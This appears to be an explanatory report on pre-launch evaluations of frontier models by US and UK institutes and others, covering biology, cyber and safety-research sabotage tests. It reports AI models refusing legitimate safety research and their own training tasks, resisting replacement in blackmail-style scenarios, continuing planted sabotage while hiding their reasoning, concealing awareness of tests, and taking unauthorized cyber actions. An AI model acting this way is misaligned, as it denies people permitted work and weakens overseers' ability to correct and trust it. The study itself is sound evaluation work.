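The result does not show that Sonnet could help someone make a biological weapon, because CAISI tested ordinary research skills, not weapons knowledge. Tools had no clear effect on Sonnet's answers to 33 questions about cloning DNA. It remained well below the experts on those questions and on questions about laboratory protocols and scientific figures. CAISI wrote that once a model reaches expert level on questions like these, testers need other methods, such as human uplift studies in a laboratory.

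More elicitation might have raised the other scores too. CAISI expected that web search, access to research papers and tools designed for the questions would help. Its work on o1 a month later also supports the idea that more elicitation raises scores. With the same kind of tools, o1 was below expert level on the cloning questions when it answered each one once, but matched the experts when CAISI had it answer each question 20 times and took the most common answer. CAISI did not use repeated answers on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

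When CAISI rewrote 200 of the multiple-choice sequence questions as open-ended ones, o1's scores generally fell. Some of the wrong answers were very close, such as 380 where the correct length was 379. An automatic grader marks such an answer wrong, even though the difference might not matter to a person doing the laboratory work.

### o1 and the cryptography challenges

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges at least once in ten attempts, and the best comparison models solved 14. It solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. The fastest human teams in the original competitions took 36, 42 and 65 minutes to solve those three.

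The o1 model probably had some ability in cryptography that the other models lacked, or at least had not shown in this setup. It solved one of the three challenges in all ten attempts, which is unlikely to be luck. The evidence for a general advance in hacking is weaker. The standard errors overlap, and if o1 and a comparison model were equally good, there would still be about a one in eight chance that one of them would do better on all four of the challenges where their results differed. The challenges are also puzzles with deliberate weaknesses, so solving them is much easier than breaking the encryption that protects a bank.

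On AISI's cyber suite, by contrast, o1 did no better than the new Sonnet and solved none of the vulnerability tasks that the other models had failed. The difference from the Cybench result may come from the choice of challenges or from o1's trouble with tools. Either way, the overlap between the institutes' tests was useful, because a gain like the one on Cybench could justify a deeper look under AISI's tiers, and AISI's own tests would not have shown it.

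More elicitation could well have raised o1's score. It solved one of the three cryptography challenges only once in ten attempts, so a team that made a single attempt would probably not have seen it succeed. It may have been able to solve other challenges even less often.

The limit of 100 messages probably also lowered o1's success rate. Cutting the limit to 50 had lowered the new Sonnet's success rate by less than one point, but o1 kept solving more challenges as it used more messages, after the other models had mostly levelled off.

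The faults in the early version may also have lowered the score. In an AISI test called "Bugged Tools", where the agent must notice that a tool is giving wrong results, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and its predecessor o1-preview in 73%. A drop that large in a newer model suggests a problem with the setup or the early version, though o1 may have been worse at the task. The institutes wrote that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions.

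### What they could not conclude in the time

The institutes called both sets of findings preliminary. They expected users to find techniques that would get better results from the models, and said that more time, resources and agent designs would allow firmer conclusions. They had also spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would cost, which may have lowered the scores.

AISI said it could not assess the ceiling of o1's cyber abilities because of the exercise's "time constraints and limitations", and that it wanted to do more elicitation and manual testing. CAISI thought future safeguard tests could use more time to develop jailbreaks, to get closer to what a well-funded attacker could do.

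Limited time also affected the quality of the data. In the Sonnet exercise, AISI did not run some software tasks as many times as it had planned, and it may have counted some technical faults as model failures. It thought it had fixed most of these problems.

More time would not have fixed every gap in the tests. AISI's cyber suites had few tasks above apprentice level and none at the level of a hostile state's hackers. AISI also had no automated tests of social engineering (tricking people into giving access). CAISI was unsure how o1's biology scores translated into real danger, partly because there were no laboratory studies to compare them with. Irving told TIME that the science of testing was not strong enough to rule out all risks with confidence.

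### What has happened since

Later models have far exceeded these scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench in a comparison CAISI published in December 2025. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online, so some of its successes may not have been genuine, but three cases are too few to account for most of the gap. By 2026, the institutes were testing whether models could take over a simulated company network from start to finish.

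Their published accounts of tests on unreleased models have also become narrower. Of the posts AISI had listed by late October 2026, none after the o1 report describes a pre-launch test of a named model across several risk areas. Its posts on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are about cyber abilities, and its post on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 is about alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers and users intend.

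CAISI still publishes broad evaluations, but the clear examples are of Chinese models that were already public, so it had no launch deadline to meet. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking covers cyber, software engineering, science, mathematics and censorship, and CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five areas.

In July 2026, the two institutes published another joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It appeared a week after the Chinese model's release and a few days before its developer's target date for making it available for download. The evaluation covers only cyber capabilities, and the institutes ran a reduced set of tests because of how the model was hosted.

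Testing may be broader than the public account of it. Even in 2024, AISI did not publish its biology findings on Sonnet and o1, and it often withholds results for security and intellectual property reasons.

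## The US one-week biology tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

CAISI had about a week before launch to test each of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, for biological risk. Opus 4.5 launched in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Almost everything public about the two tests comes from a few sentences in Anthropic's system cards.

### What CAISI did with Opus 4.5

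Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes a one-week testing period that included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". CAISI assessed how well the model could suggest accurate laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) and propose novel ideas for biological threats. The other days were probably spent on setup, analysis and reporting. Anthropic does not say who took part, which version of the model they tested or what they concluded.

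Anthropic grouped the test with its evidence on whether Opus 4.5 could substantially help a state weapons program with moderate resources. A model with that ability would need stronger safeguards than the ones Anthropic used. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.5 fell short of this threshold, but wrote that the case was less clear than it would like. It also wrote that red-teaming by various third parties had shown some increase in risk, though not enough to require more protection. CAISI may have been one of those third parties. If so, Anthropic considered its findings, but there is no public sign that the findings changed the launch.

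### What CAISI did with Opus 4.6

For Opus 4.6, CAISI again had a week to test biology, working with other parts of the US government that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) does not name. They assessed whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and "actionable ideas for biology experts in a national security context". Anthropic again gives no result. Anthropic's description no longer mentions novel or creative ideas, so CAISI may have changed the test, or Anthropic may have worded it differently.

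CAISI also had one week to test cyber capabilities, though Anthropic does not say whether it was the same week. CAISI ran the model on hundreds of cyber challenges and had it help security specialists with real tasks in sessions over several days. The testers found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open- and closed-source software, and CAISI planned to report them to the software's maintainers.

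Cyber results are easier to confirm in a week than biology results. A specialist can check a suspected vulnerability by trying to exploit it on a test machine. Nobody can safely try out a new idea for a biological threat, so testers have to rely on experts' opinions of it.

Testing both biology and cyber may not have made either test much shallower. A virologist can add little to a cyber test, so dropping one area allows deeper testing of the other only by freeing staff and time that both need, such as the engineers who connect to the model.

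Anthropic says CAISI and AISI together covered four areas before each launch: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; safeguards; and misalignment, which AISI tested in both models. Neither card describes a chemical test by CAISI, although CAISI's agreements cover chemical risks and Anthropic says it runs no specific chemical tests of its own. CAISI may have run a chemical test that Anthropic did not describe.

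### Why biology is hard to hurry

Question sets take only hours to run but mostly measure knowledge, and the best models now outscore experts on many of them. On one set of virology questions, experts averaged 22% and Opus 4.5 scored 48%. Anthropic also used four parts of LAB-Bench, a test CAISI had relied on in 2024, and Opus 4.5 beat the human baseline on three of them.

By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered its automated tests for the state-program threshold largely saturated, meaning scores were too high to rule out a dangerous ability. It relied mainly on expert red-teaming and human uplift studies instead. Saturation is a serious problem for testers with only a week, because low scores on a question set used to reassure them quickly.

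The table shows how long some of those slower tests took, excluding recruitment, preparation and grading. The times come from Anthropic's two system cards and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Participants | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming of Opus 4.5 for Anthropic | One outside expert | Two days |
| Uplift study with Opus 4.6: writing a laboratory protocol | Experts at PhD level | Three days |
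| Uplift study with Opus 4.6: designing new research | 20 biologists with PhDs | Up to 20 hours each, over three days |
| Uplift study in a laboratory | 153 novices | Eight weeks |

Expert red-teaming can fit in a week, but few people know dangerous biology well enough to recognize a good answer. One person's judgment is also weak evidence. The expert who tested Opus 4.5 found that, unlike earlier models, it produced some ideas that were credible as biological threats. Anthropic called this a preliminary warning sign and planned further tests. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic brought in more than a dozen experts, who generally agreed that the model sped up research but did not consistently produce new insights.

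Uplift studies of written work can also be short if the participants and graders are ready. In Anthropic's protocol-writing study, experts with access to Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a control group with only the internet. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal, as would an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of a possible 18. The group with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical errors.

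The time allowed probably affected these results. Participants had four days with Opus 4.5 but three with Opus 4.6, and those using Opus 4.6 made about one more critical error on average, although it did better on Anthropic's wider set of biology tests. Anthropic said the different conditions might explain some of the gap. Shortening a study to meet a deadline may therefore make a model look less helpful than it is. A good written protocol also may not lead to success in a laboratory.

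### An eight-week laboratory trial

The laboratory study in the table shows the time and people needed to measure practical help directly. Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core sequence.

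Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. People with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest drop to more than a doubling.

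Even a trial this large could miss a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, it had a good chance of detecting an effect on completion of the core sequence only if models raised the rate from about 7% to above 20%. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices dramatically better at this work, but much weaker evidence about experts, the group CAISI was asking about with Opus 4.6.

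The results came out on February 18, 2026, thirteen days after Anthropic launched Opus 4.6. A METR researcher helped lead the trial. METR (2026) reports that it took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Computer-based studies can also be slow. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without science backgrounds worked through written and multiple-choice tasks over two months.

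The METR post proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quick tests that evaluators run on each new model. A government team with one week could then compare a new model's scores with those of a model whose effect on people was already known. The comparison would be least useful for a model much stronger than any in the last trial. The approach also depends on the developer being able to tighten safeguards after launch. METR acknowledges that this is not possible for every release, and a developer cannot take back a model it has let people download.

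### What a week of government testing adds

Anthropic had already run question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming and uplift studies on both models. The strongest reason for CAISI to test them too is that the government has access to sensitive information about possible attackers. Anthropic wrote that, partly because of restrictions on information, it had a limited understanding of who might build such weapons, which abilities they would need and how those abilities would translate into real danger. An official with access to intelligence might recognize that a model's seemingly unremarkable answer solves a problem that has held back a real weapons program.

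Anthropic does not test its models for nuclear risks itself. It relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and the two have worked together since February 2024. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level measurements and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results. CAISI may have kept its biology findings out of the system cards for similar reasons.

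This also helps explain why CAISI would spend a short window on red-teaming. Repeating Anthropic's question sets would have checked the company's scores, but those scores could no longer rule much out. Anthropic could learn something new by having people with classified knowledge question the model for two or three days.

A government tester is also independent, so it can judge the results by a standard that the developer did not set. Anthropic chooses the thresholds for its own tests and can change them. After the Opus 4.5 study, it lowered its threshold for concern from 4.5 critical errors to 1.8, so a result must now have fewer errors to reach it. Anthropic consulted experts first, and neither model had reached even the old threshold.

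Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it and to analyze the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation, though it did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. CAISI can provide an independent check if it uses its own software and people.

With only a week to test, CAISI still has to take a good deal on trust. Anthropic ran its slower biology tests on an earlier snapshot without refusal training, and judged from automated scores that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model. If CAISI used the same snapshot, it had to either accept that judgment or spend part of its week repeating the comparison.

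CAISI and AISI probably did not have Anthropic's final report on the model's capabilities while they were testing. In both cards, published at launch, Anthropic says that they "will also receive" a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic may have shared earlier results, which could have helped CAISI decide where to look.

### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, has published much more about a test of similar length. It had access to two snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. SecureBio ran a prebuilt suite of four question sets and two sets of agent tasks on the later snapshot. Three of its PhD scientists also spent about 22 hours in total questioning both snapshots by hand. CAISI's red-teaming of Opus 4.5 may have involved far more work than that, depending on how many people took part.

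GPT-5.5 outscored the human experts on all four question sets. It did well on the first set of agent tasks but did not beat the best released models. On the second set, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous biology requests before they reach the model, but the model still had its refusal training. Some of its refusals contained part of the answer. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards, so it could not say how well they would stop one.

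CAISI also tested GPT-5.5, with access to a version that had reduced refusals. According to OpenAI, CAISI and its government partners looked at whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical national security scenarios. They found no sign of a broad increase in relevant abilities over a version of GPT-5 without refusal training. This is more than Anthropic published about either Opus test, and it suggests that developers can publish a one-sentence result even when the details are secret. But the finding only compares GPT-5.5 with a model from August 2025, and OpenAI does not say how capable CAISI judged that earlier model to be. If the GPT-5.5 version still refused some requests, the comparison would also have made GPT-5.5 look weaker than it was.

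A tester's own report also lets readers check the developer's summary. OpenAI wrote that SecureBio found stronger guardrails in GPT-5.5 than in the previous leading OpenAI model. In its own report, SecureBio described GPT-5.5's redirection of risky requests as consistent with earlier models such as GPT-5.4. The two accounts may differ only in emphasis. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of CAISI's work this way.

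SecureBio's later tests show that refusals can hide a model's abilities. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version, with neither filters nor refusal training. This version set a record on one agent task that the normal version refused outright. SecureBio says in its published principles that it asks for such versions and discloses which ones it receives.

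SecureBio had more time with GPT-6.2 Astra that fall. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave it access on October 26, 22 days before launch, and it delivered preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio found that an early version with the outside filters off rarely refused the requests in one of its tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those versions would have missed this weakness in one layer of protection. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before launch.

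## The UK tests of Claude models for sabotage of safety research

While CAISI tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities, AISI tested the same models for a dangerous propensity, meaning something a model tends to do unprompted. AISI mainly asked whether the model would sabotage an AI company's safety research if the company used it as a research assistant.

AI companies already use their models for research, so a model inclined to sabotage safety research would have many chances to do so. It could, for instance, weaken a new model's guardrails or insert subtle bugs into the software that oversees it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* (2025). Undetected sabotage could make later models less safe.

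AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Propensities are hard to measure quickly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model that behaves well while suspecting a test may behave differently in real use, whereas breaking into a practice server shows that it has the skill whether or not it suspects a test.

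### Under a week with Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025 and launched the model on September 29. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) says AISI and Apollo Research, the private evaluator, sent their first findings on "fairly short notice". AISI called its work a preliminary exploration.

AISI tested for self-preservation, and not yet for research sabotage, using scenarios in which the model learns that its operators will replace it. To save time, it built on an auditing tool that Anthropic had shared before release and on Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment scenarios, in one of which an AI assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. An automated judge classified the new model as acting to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. When the new model did resist replacement,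 it tended to give reasons other than self-preservation, such as doubts about whether the replacement was legitimate.

Sonnet 4.5 also mentioned testing, unprompted, in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. This makes the improvement harder to interpret, because Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved "unusually well" after recognizing a test (quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*).

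The model's stated suspicions of being tested could explain only a small part of the change. If suspicion always prevented self-preservation and were equally likely in every scenario, the extra mentions would account for a drop by a factor of about 1.2 relative to Sonnet 4, compared with the actual 1.9. But the model may have suspected a test more often than it mentioned one, or mostly in the scenarios most likely to elicit self-preservation. AISI advised readers to use its figures only to compare models, not to estimate how often any of them would behave this way in normal use.

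### How the sabotage test works

AISI moved on to testing for research sabotage when it evaluated Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. The method builds on Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, in which one language model tests another.

Testers begin by writing a scenario in which the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. They choose a setting for each of four factors:

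- Motivation is the purpose of the research. It may bear on safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or it may be ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematics.
- Activity is the job itself, such as writing training data, summarizing experiments or choosing a monitor for live traffic.
- Replacement threat depends on whether the research would change the tested model or a different one.
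- Autonomy depends on whether the model works alone or with a user.

A second model, the evaluator, then runs the scenario. Souly and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5 for this. The evaluator writes the tested model's instructions, plays the user and makes up the output of any tool the tested model calls, so the tested model's actions have no real effects.

The evaluator can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach, which it often does when the model refuses or suspects a test. A single scenario can then have several branches, and the result depends on how testers count them. If a model mentions testing in the first of two branches but not the second, the rate is 100% if any branch counts, 50% if the branches are averaged, and 0% if only the last branch counts, so Souly and colleagues kept these three measures separate.

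Each scenario gives the model chances to do the job badly on purpose. An automated grader has notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in that scenario, and it flags suspicious runs for people to check. For the Opus 4.5 report, staff read a sample of the flagged runs and found only false alarms. In most, the model had made a poor choice but given a reasonable justification for it.

AISI had no confirmed case of sabotage on which to tune the grader, so nobody knows how much real sabotage it would miss. Testing it on known saboteurs would help, and Anthropic has run this kind of check on its own audit, though not on AISI's. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless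 models. This is good evidence that Anthropic's audit can catch an open saboteur, but the test did not include saboteurs that hide.

The evaluator, which AISI had told to look for misalignment, also caused problems by sometimes turning harmless tasks into questionable ones. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about solving students' homework instead of teaching them, which models sometimes refused. Souly and colleagues added versions of the ordinary tasks without this pressure to measure its effect.

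### What AISI reused and what it fitted to the model

Testers can reuse most of the method on any model, including the four factors, the grader and the questions about evaluation awareness. They can also run older models through the same scenarios for comparison.

AISI adapted two parts of its testing to the Claude models. It based the safety-related motivations on subjects that had produced unusual reactions from Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.5. It also built a scaffold that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, because Petri's standard version often gave the model suspiciously convenient tools or an unrealistic user. Staff worked out how Claude Code operates by intercepting the requests it sends to Anthropic. They probably did much of this work before the eight days began, since it would have been hard to finish in that time.

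The imitation made the sabotage scenarios more realistic. When Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two scaffolds, it judged AISI's version less like a test 74% of the time.

Fitting the scenarios to particular models also biases comparisons. AISI ran the same scenarios on GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which refused far less often than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Some of that gap may be real, but AISI had chosen the subjects because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 reacted to them. Subjects chosen the same way for GPT-5 might have given a different ranking.

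### Eight days with Opus 4.5

AISI began testing a snapshot of Opus 4.5 on November 13, 2025. It found no sabotage by Opus 4.5 or any of the three comparison models.

In the UK tests, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Sometimes they objected to the purpose of the work, arguing, for example, that self-preservation is sometimes worth keeping or that a model should be free to report wrongdoing. In other cases, they objected to helping with their own training or wanted human approval for changes to a live system. The purpose of the research affected refusals much more than whether the research threatened to change the tested model itself.

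AISI's researchers saw the same behavior in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format the text of these scenarios, objecting to research that involved deception. In another case, a researcher wanted help editing transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher wrote a list of questions and answers explaining why the work was important, and the Opus 4.5 snapshot refused even then.

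An open refusal is a nuisance but not sabotage, because the user knows the work is not done. Refusals also limit what testers can learn about sabotage, since a model that declines a task has little chance to sabotage it.

To measure evaluation awareness, AISI summarized tasks from records of its own staff's work in Claude Code and reran them in the simulated setting. It then showed models pairs of transcripts of this everyday work, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to come from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But models could reliably tell the sabotage scenarios apart from real work, often because the situations were so sensitive.

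AISI concluded that it had mostly dealt with features of the environment that make a model suspect it is being tested, such as fake-looking tools, but not with suspicion caused by the task itself. It may never fully solve that second problem, because few real users ask a model to make its successor more obedient. AISI argued that this matters less if the same tasks would raise the same suspicions in real use, because the model should then behave the same way in tests and in real use. That argument is reasonable for work that companies actually give their models, but less convincing for rare, high-stakes tasks, where a model inside a company might have much better evidence that the situation is real.

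Anthropic released a slightly different version from the one AISI tested. Anthropic wrote that the released version refused harmless requests somewhat less often and mentioned testing somewhat more often. Anthropic's own tests showed no significant change in behavior related to sabotage, so the company expected AISI's main finding to hold.

### Three working days with Opus 4.6

AISI already had a method in place, so it needed only three working days to compare Opus 4.6 with two older models. It again found no sabotage. The table gives its other main results, which Anthropic published in the model's system card.

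| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |
| Mentioned testing without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked the test from a pair of transcripts | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognized a single transcript as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned testing much less often than the older models but was much better at recognizing a test when asked. A team that only counted mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was disappearing. Anthropic's own tests gave similar results to AISI's. The company wrote that the model was adept at telling tests from real use but "not consistently forthright about this awareness".

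The drop in refusals is probably real, but it may overstate how much the model changed. Scenarios that AISI picked because older models reacted badly to them are likely to make a new model look better by comparison. Anthropic also knew about the refusals from AISI's earlier audit and had built its own test for them. That narrow test showed a larger improvement than Anthropic's broad audit, which found only a slight one. Opus 4.6 still refused safety research more often than the same tasks with an ordinary purpose. However, it was more willing to accept a user's explanation and often finished the work while stating its disapproval.

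AISI's figures for a single model also varied widely between rounds. The table shows how often each model mentioned testing without being prompted, and when the results came out.

| Model | September 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 16.6% | 26.5% (36.3% with reasoning) | 11.4% | not reported |
| Opus 4.5 | not tested | 12.7% (17.1% with reasoning) | 11.0% | not reported |
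| Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | 2.3% | 0% |

In November, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing about twice as often as Opus 4.5. In February, the two were almost level. AISI had probably changed the scenarios or the way it counted, so these figures, like the capability scores from 2024, are of little use except for comparison within the same round.

AISI said it could not rule out that a model would sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. A model's awareness that it was being tested could also have changed its behavior. AISI tried only a limited number of scenarios, and it tested no route to loss of control other than sabotage of safety research.

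Later tests showed that models can also cause harm outside safety research. In the 2026 cyber tests where agents used their internet access against real people, AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to approve it. AISI had turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the setup was unlike commercial use. Still, finding no research sabotage would have been a poor guide to whether a model would act this way. AISI has since widened its tests. In September 2026, it published simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other programs depend on, more often than earlier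 OpenAI models did.

### Why Apollo declined to assess the same model

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, ten days before launch. In preliminary testing, it saw no egregious misalignment but found that the model often remarked on being in a test. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it could learn little about the model's alignment without lengthy new experiments. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in a joint statement that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

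Apollo had, however, published its findings on Sonnet 4.5 despite signs that the model recognized tests. It found unambiguous references to a test in 58% of that model's runs, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1, and the model was sometimes more honest when its reasoning showed strong suspicion of being tested. The published findings included deception rates of 0%, against as much as 12% for comparison models, and Apollo warned that test awareness might account for some of the difference. Apollo did not publish how often Opus 4.6 referred to a test, so outsiders cannot tell whether test awareness had increased or Apollo had become stricter.

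Apollo's high rate of awareness seems at odds with AISI's 2.3%. The two teams tested different snapshots, but differences between the tests probably explain more of the gap. AISI had already worked to make its simulation resemble Claude Code, while Apollo would have had to develop its new experiments with less than two weeks to go. AISI's more realistic simulation does not make its clean result trustworthy, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

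Apollo's choice rests on a sound point, that a clean result is less informative when the test is less likely to catch a bad model. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage research if it had a real opportunity. If the test catches 80% of such models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If the test catches only 10% of them, because saboteurs usually recognize it and behave, the chance falls only to about 9%. Testers who cannot tell which catch rate is closer to the truth have learned little from the clean result.

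To see whether a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behavior, Anthropic has suppressed the model's internal representations of that awareness and tested it again. Outside testers would need access to the model's internals to do the same.

Readers may also remember "no sabotage found" and forget the limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that if models can tell when they are being judged, test results alone are a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume. By declining, Apollo avoided endorsing Opus 4.6 without enough evidence.

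The case for AISI's choice is that clear sabotage would have been an important finding even if the model suspected a test, and AISI could not know beforehand that it would find none. Its comparisons were also useful because they showed Anthropic that refusals had fallen and that the model had become much better at spotting tests. AISI made a narrow claim and published the claim's limits with it.

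Declining to assess a model also has a downside. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 without an alignment assessment from Apollo, and Apollo's decision did not oblige it to wait. If every evaluator withdrew when a model seemed too aware of being tested, the models best at recognizing tests would get the least outside scrutiny. Apollo partly made up for this by publishing what it saw and why it stopped, which is far more useful to readers than publishing nothing.

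Both choices were defensible given what each team had ready. AISI could investigate its narrow question in three days because it had done most of the work months earlier. Apollo judged that none of its tests would settle its broader question in time. AISI's comparisons between models are better evidence than its finding of no sabotage, which is only slightly reassuring.

### How the test became a prebuilt suite

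By April 2026, AISI had expanded the test into a suite of 297 scenarios in which models carried out whole tasks on their own. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026) gives results for pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not say how long it had to test the snapshots before release. Kirk, Souly and colleagues explain in the full report of the same name that the tested models now ran inside Claude Code.

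AISI found no unprompted sabotage by any of the four models. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused to help with safety research, though all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. Unfinished work is hard to interpret because a model could sabotage research by doing less of it.

Even a large test suite cannot rule out rare sabotage. If testers found no sabotage in 297 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That rate could be a serious problem in a company where models carry out thousands of research tasks.

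AISI also added a test of how a model responds to sabotage that is already under way. A separate model writes a realistic record of an agent undermining a research project. Testers cut the record off at various points and give it to the tested model as its own history. They then check whether the model reports and corrects the sabotage or actively continues it.

| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
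|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actively continued the sabotage | 7% | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| Hid its reasoning when it continued | 65% | does not apply | 5% | 8% |

The second row covers cases where the history already included reasoning about sabotage. "Hid its reasoning" means the model considered sabotage in its private reasoning but presented its work as harmless. AISI did not know why Mythos Preview did this so much more often than the others.

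The continuation test gives testers their first version of the sabotage test that models sometimes fail, so it can reveal differences that don't show up when every score is zero. Evaluation awareness also seems to interfere with it less. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview mentioned testing in 2.2% of continuation runs, compared with 12% of unprompted ones. Kirk and colleagues found that models rarely recognized that someone else had written their supposed history, an ability they call "prefill awareness".

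But the result is less direct evidence about real behavior, because a model would encounter such a history only if it had already begun sabotaging research or had taken over from another model that had. AISI thinks the second case could happen where several models share work. It does not know whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it. Anthropic was disappointed by the result but considered it a fairly narrow weakness.

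In the external testing that Anthropic reports for Mythos Preview, results also differed between checkpoints. An earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%. Developers may be able to train away a bad tendency in the last few weeks before release, so a worrying propensity result from an early version is weaker evidence about the released model than a worrying capability result would be.

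AISI will need to update the suite between testing windows, because the realism it added in 2025 was already becoming less effective. In November 2025, the best model identified AISI's simulated version of everyday work only 62% of the time. In what appears to be a similar comparison, Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time and Opus 4.6 76%. Opus 4.7 had the best continuation result, but Kirk and colleagues found that it mentioned testing notably more often in the unprompted test, which makes its good behavior there harder to trust.

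AISI kept testing new Claude models, including Opus 4.8, which Anthropic described in a system card in May 2026. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 that September, AISI could not run the suite on it before launch. AISI could still have tested Fable 5.1, a public model that, as Ticong notes, has the same underlying model but blocks some sensitive work. But any findings would have come too late to affect the launch. AISI might also have had to work without the model's full reasoning, as it did with GPT-5, which would have made it hard to tell whether the model suspected a test or was hiding sabotage.

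## The UK cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview's ability to carry out cyberattacks two weeks before it published its sabotage results for the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* came out on April 13, 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI calls this pre-deployment testing but has not disclosed when its access began, so these dates don't show how long it tested the model. Around the end of April, AISI published similar results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

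AISI gave both models capture-the-flag tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks, which security specialists call cyber ranges.

### The capture-the-flag scores

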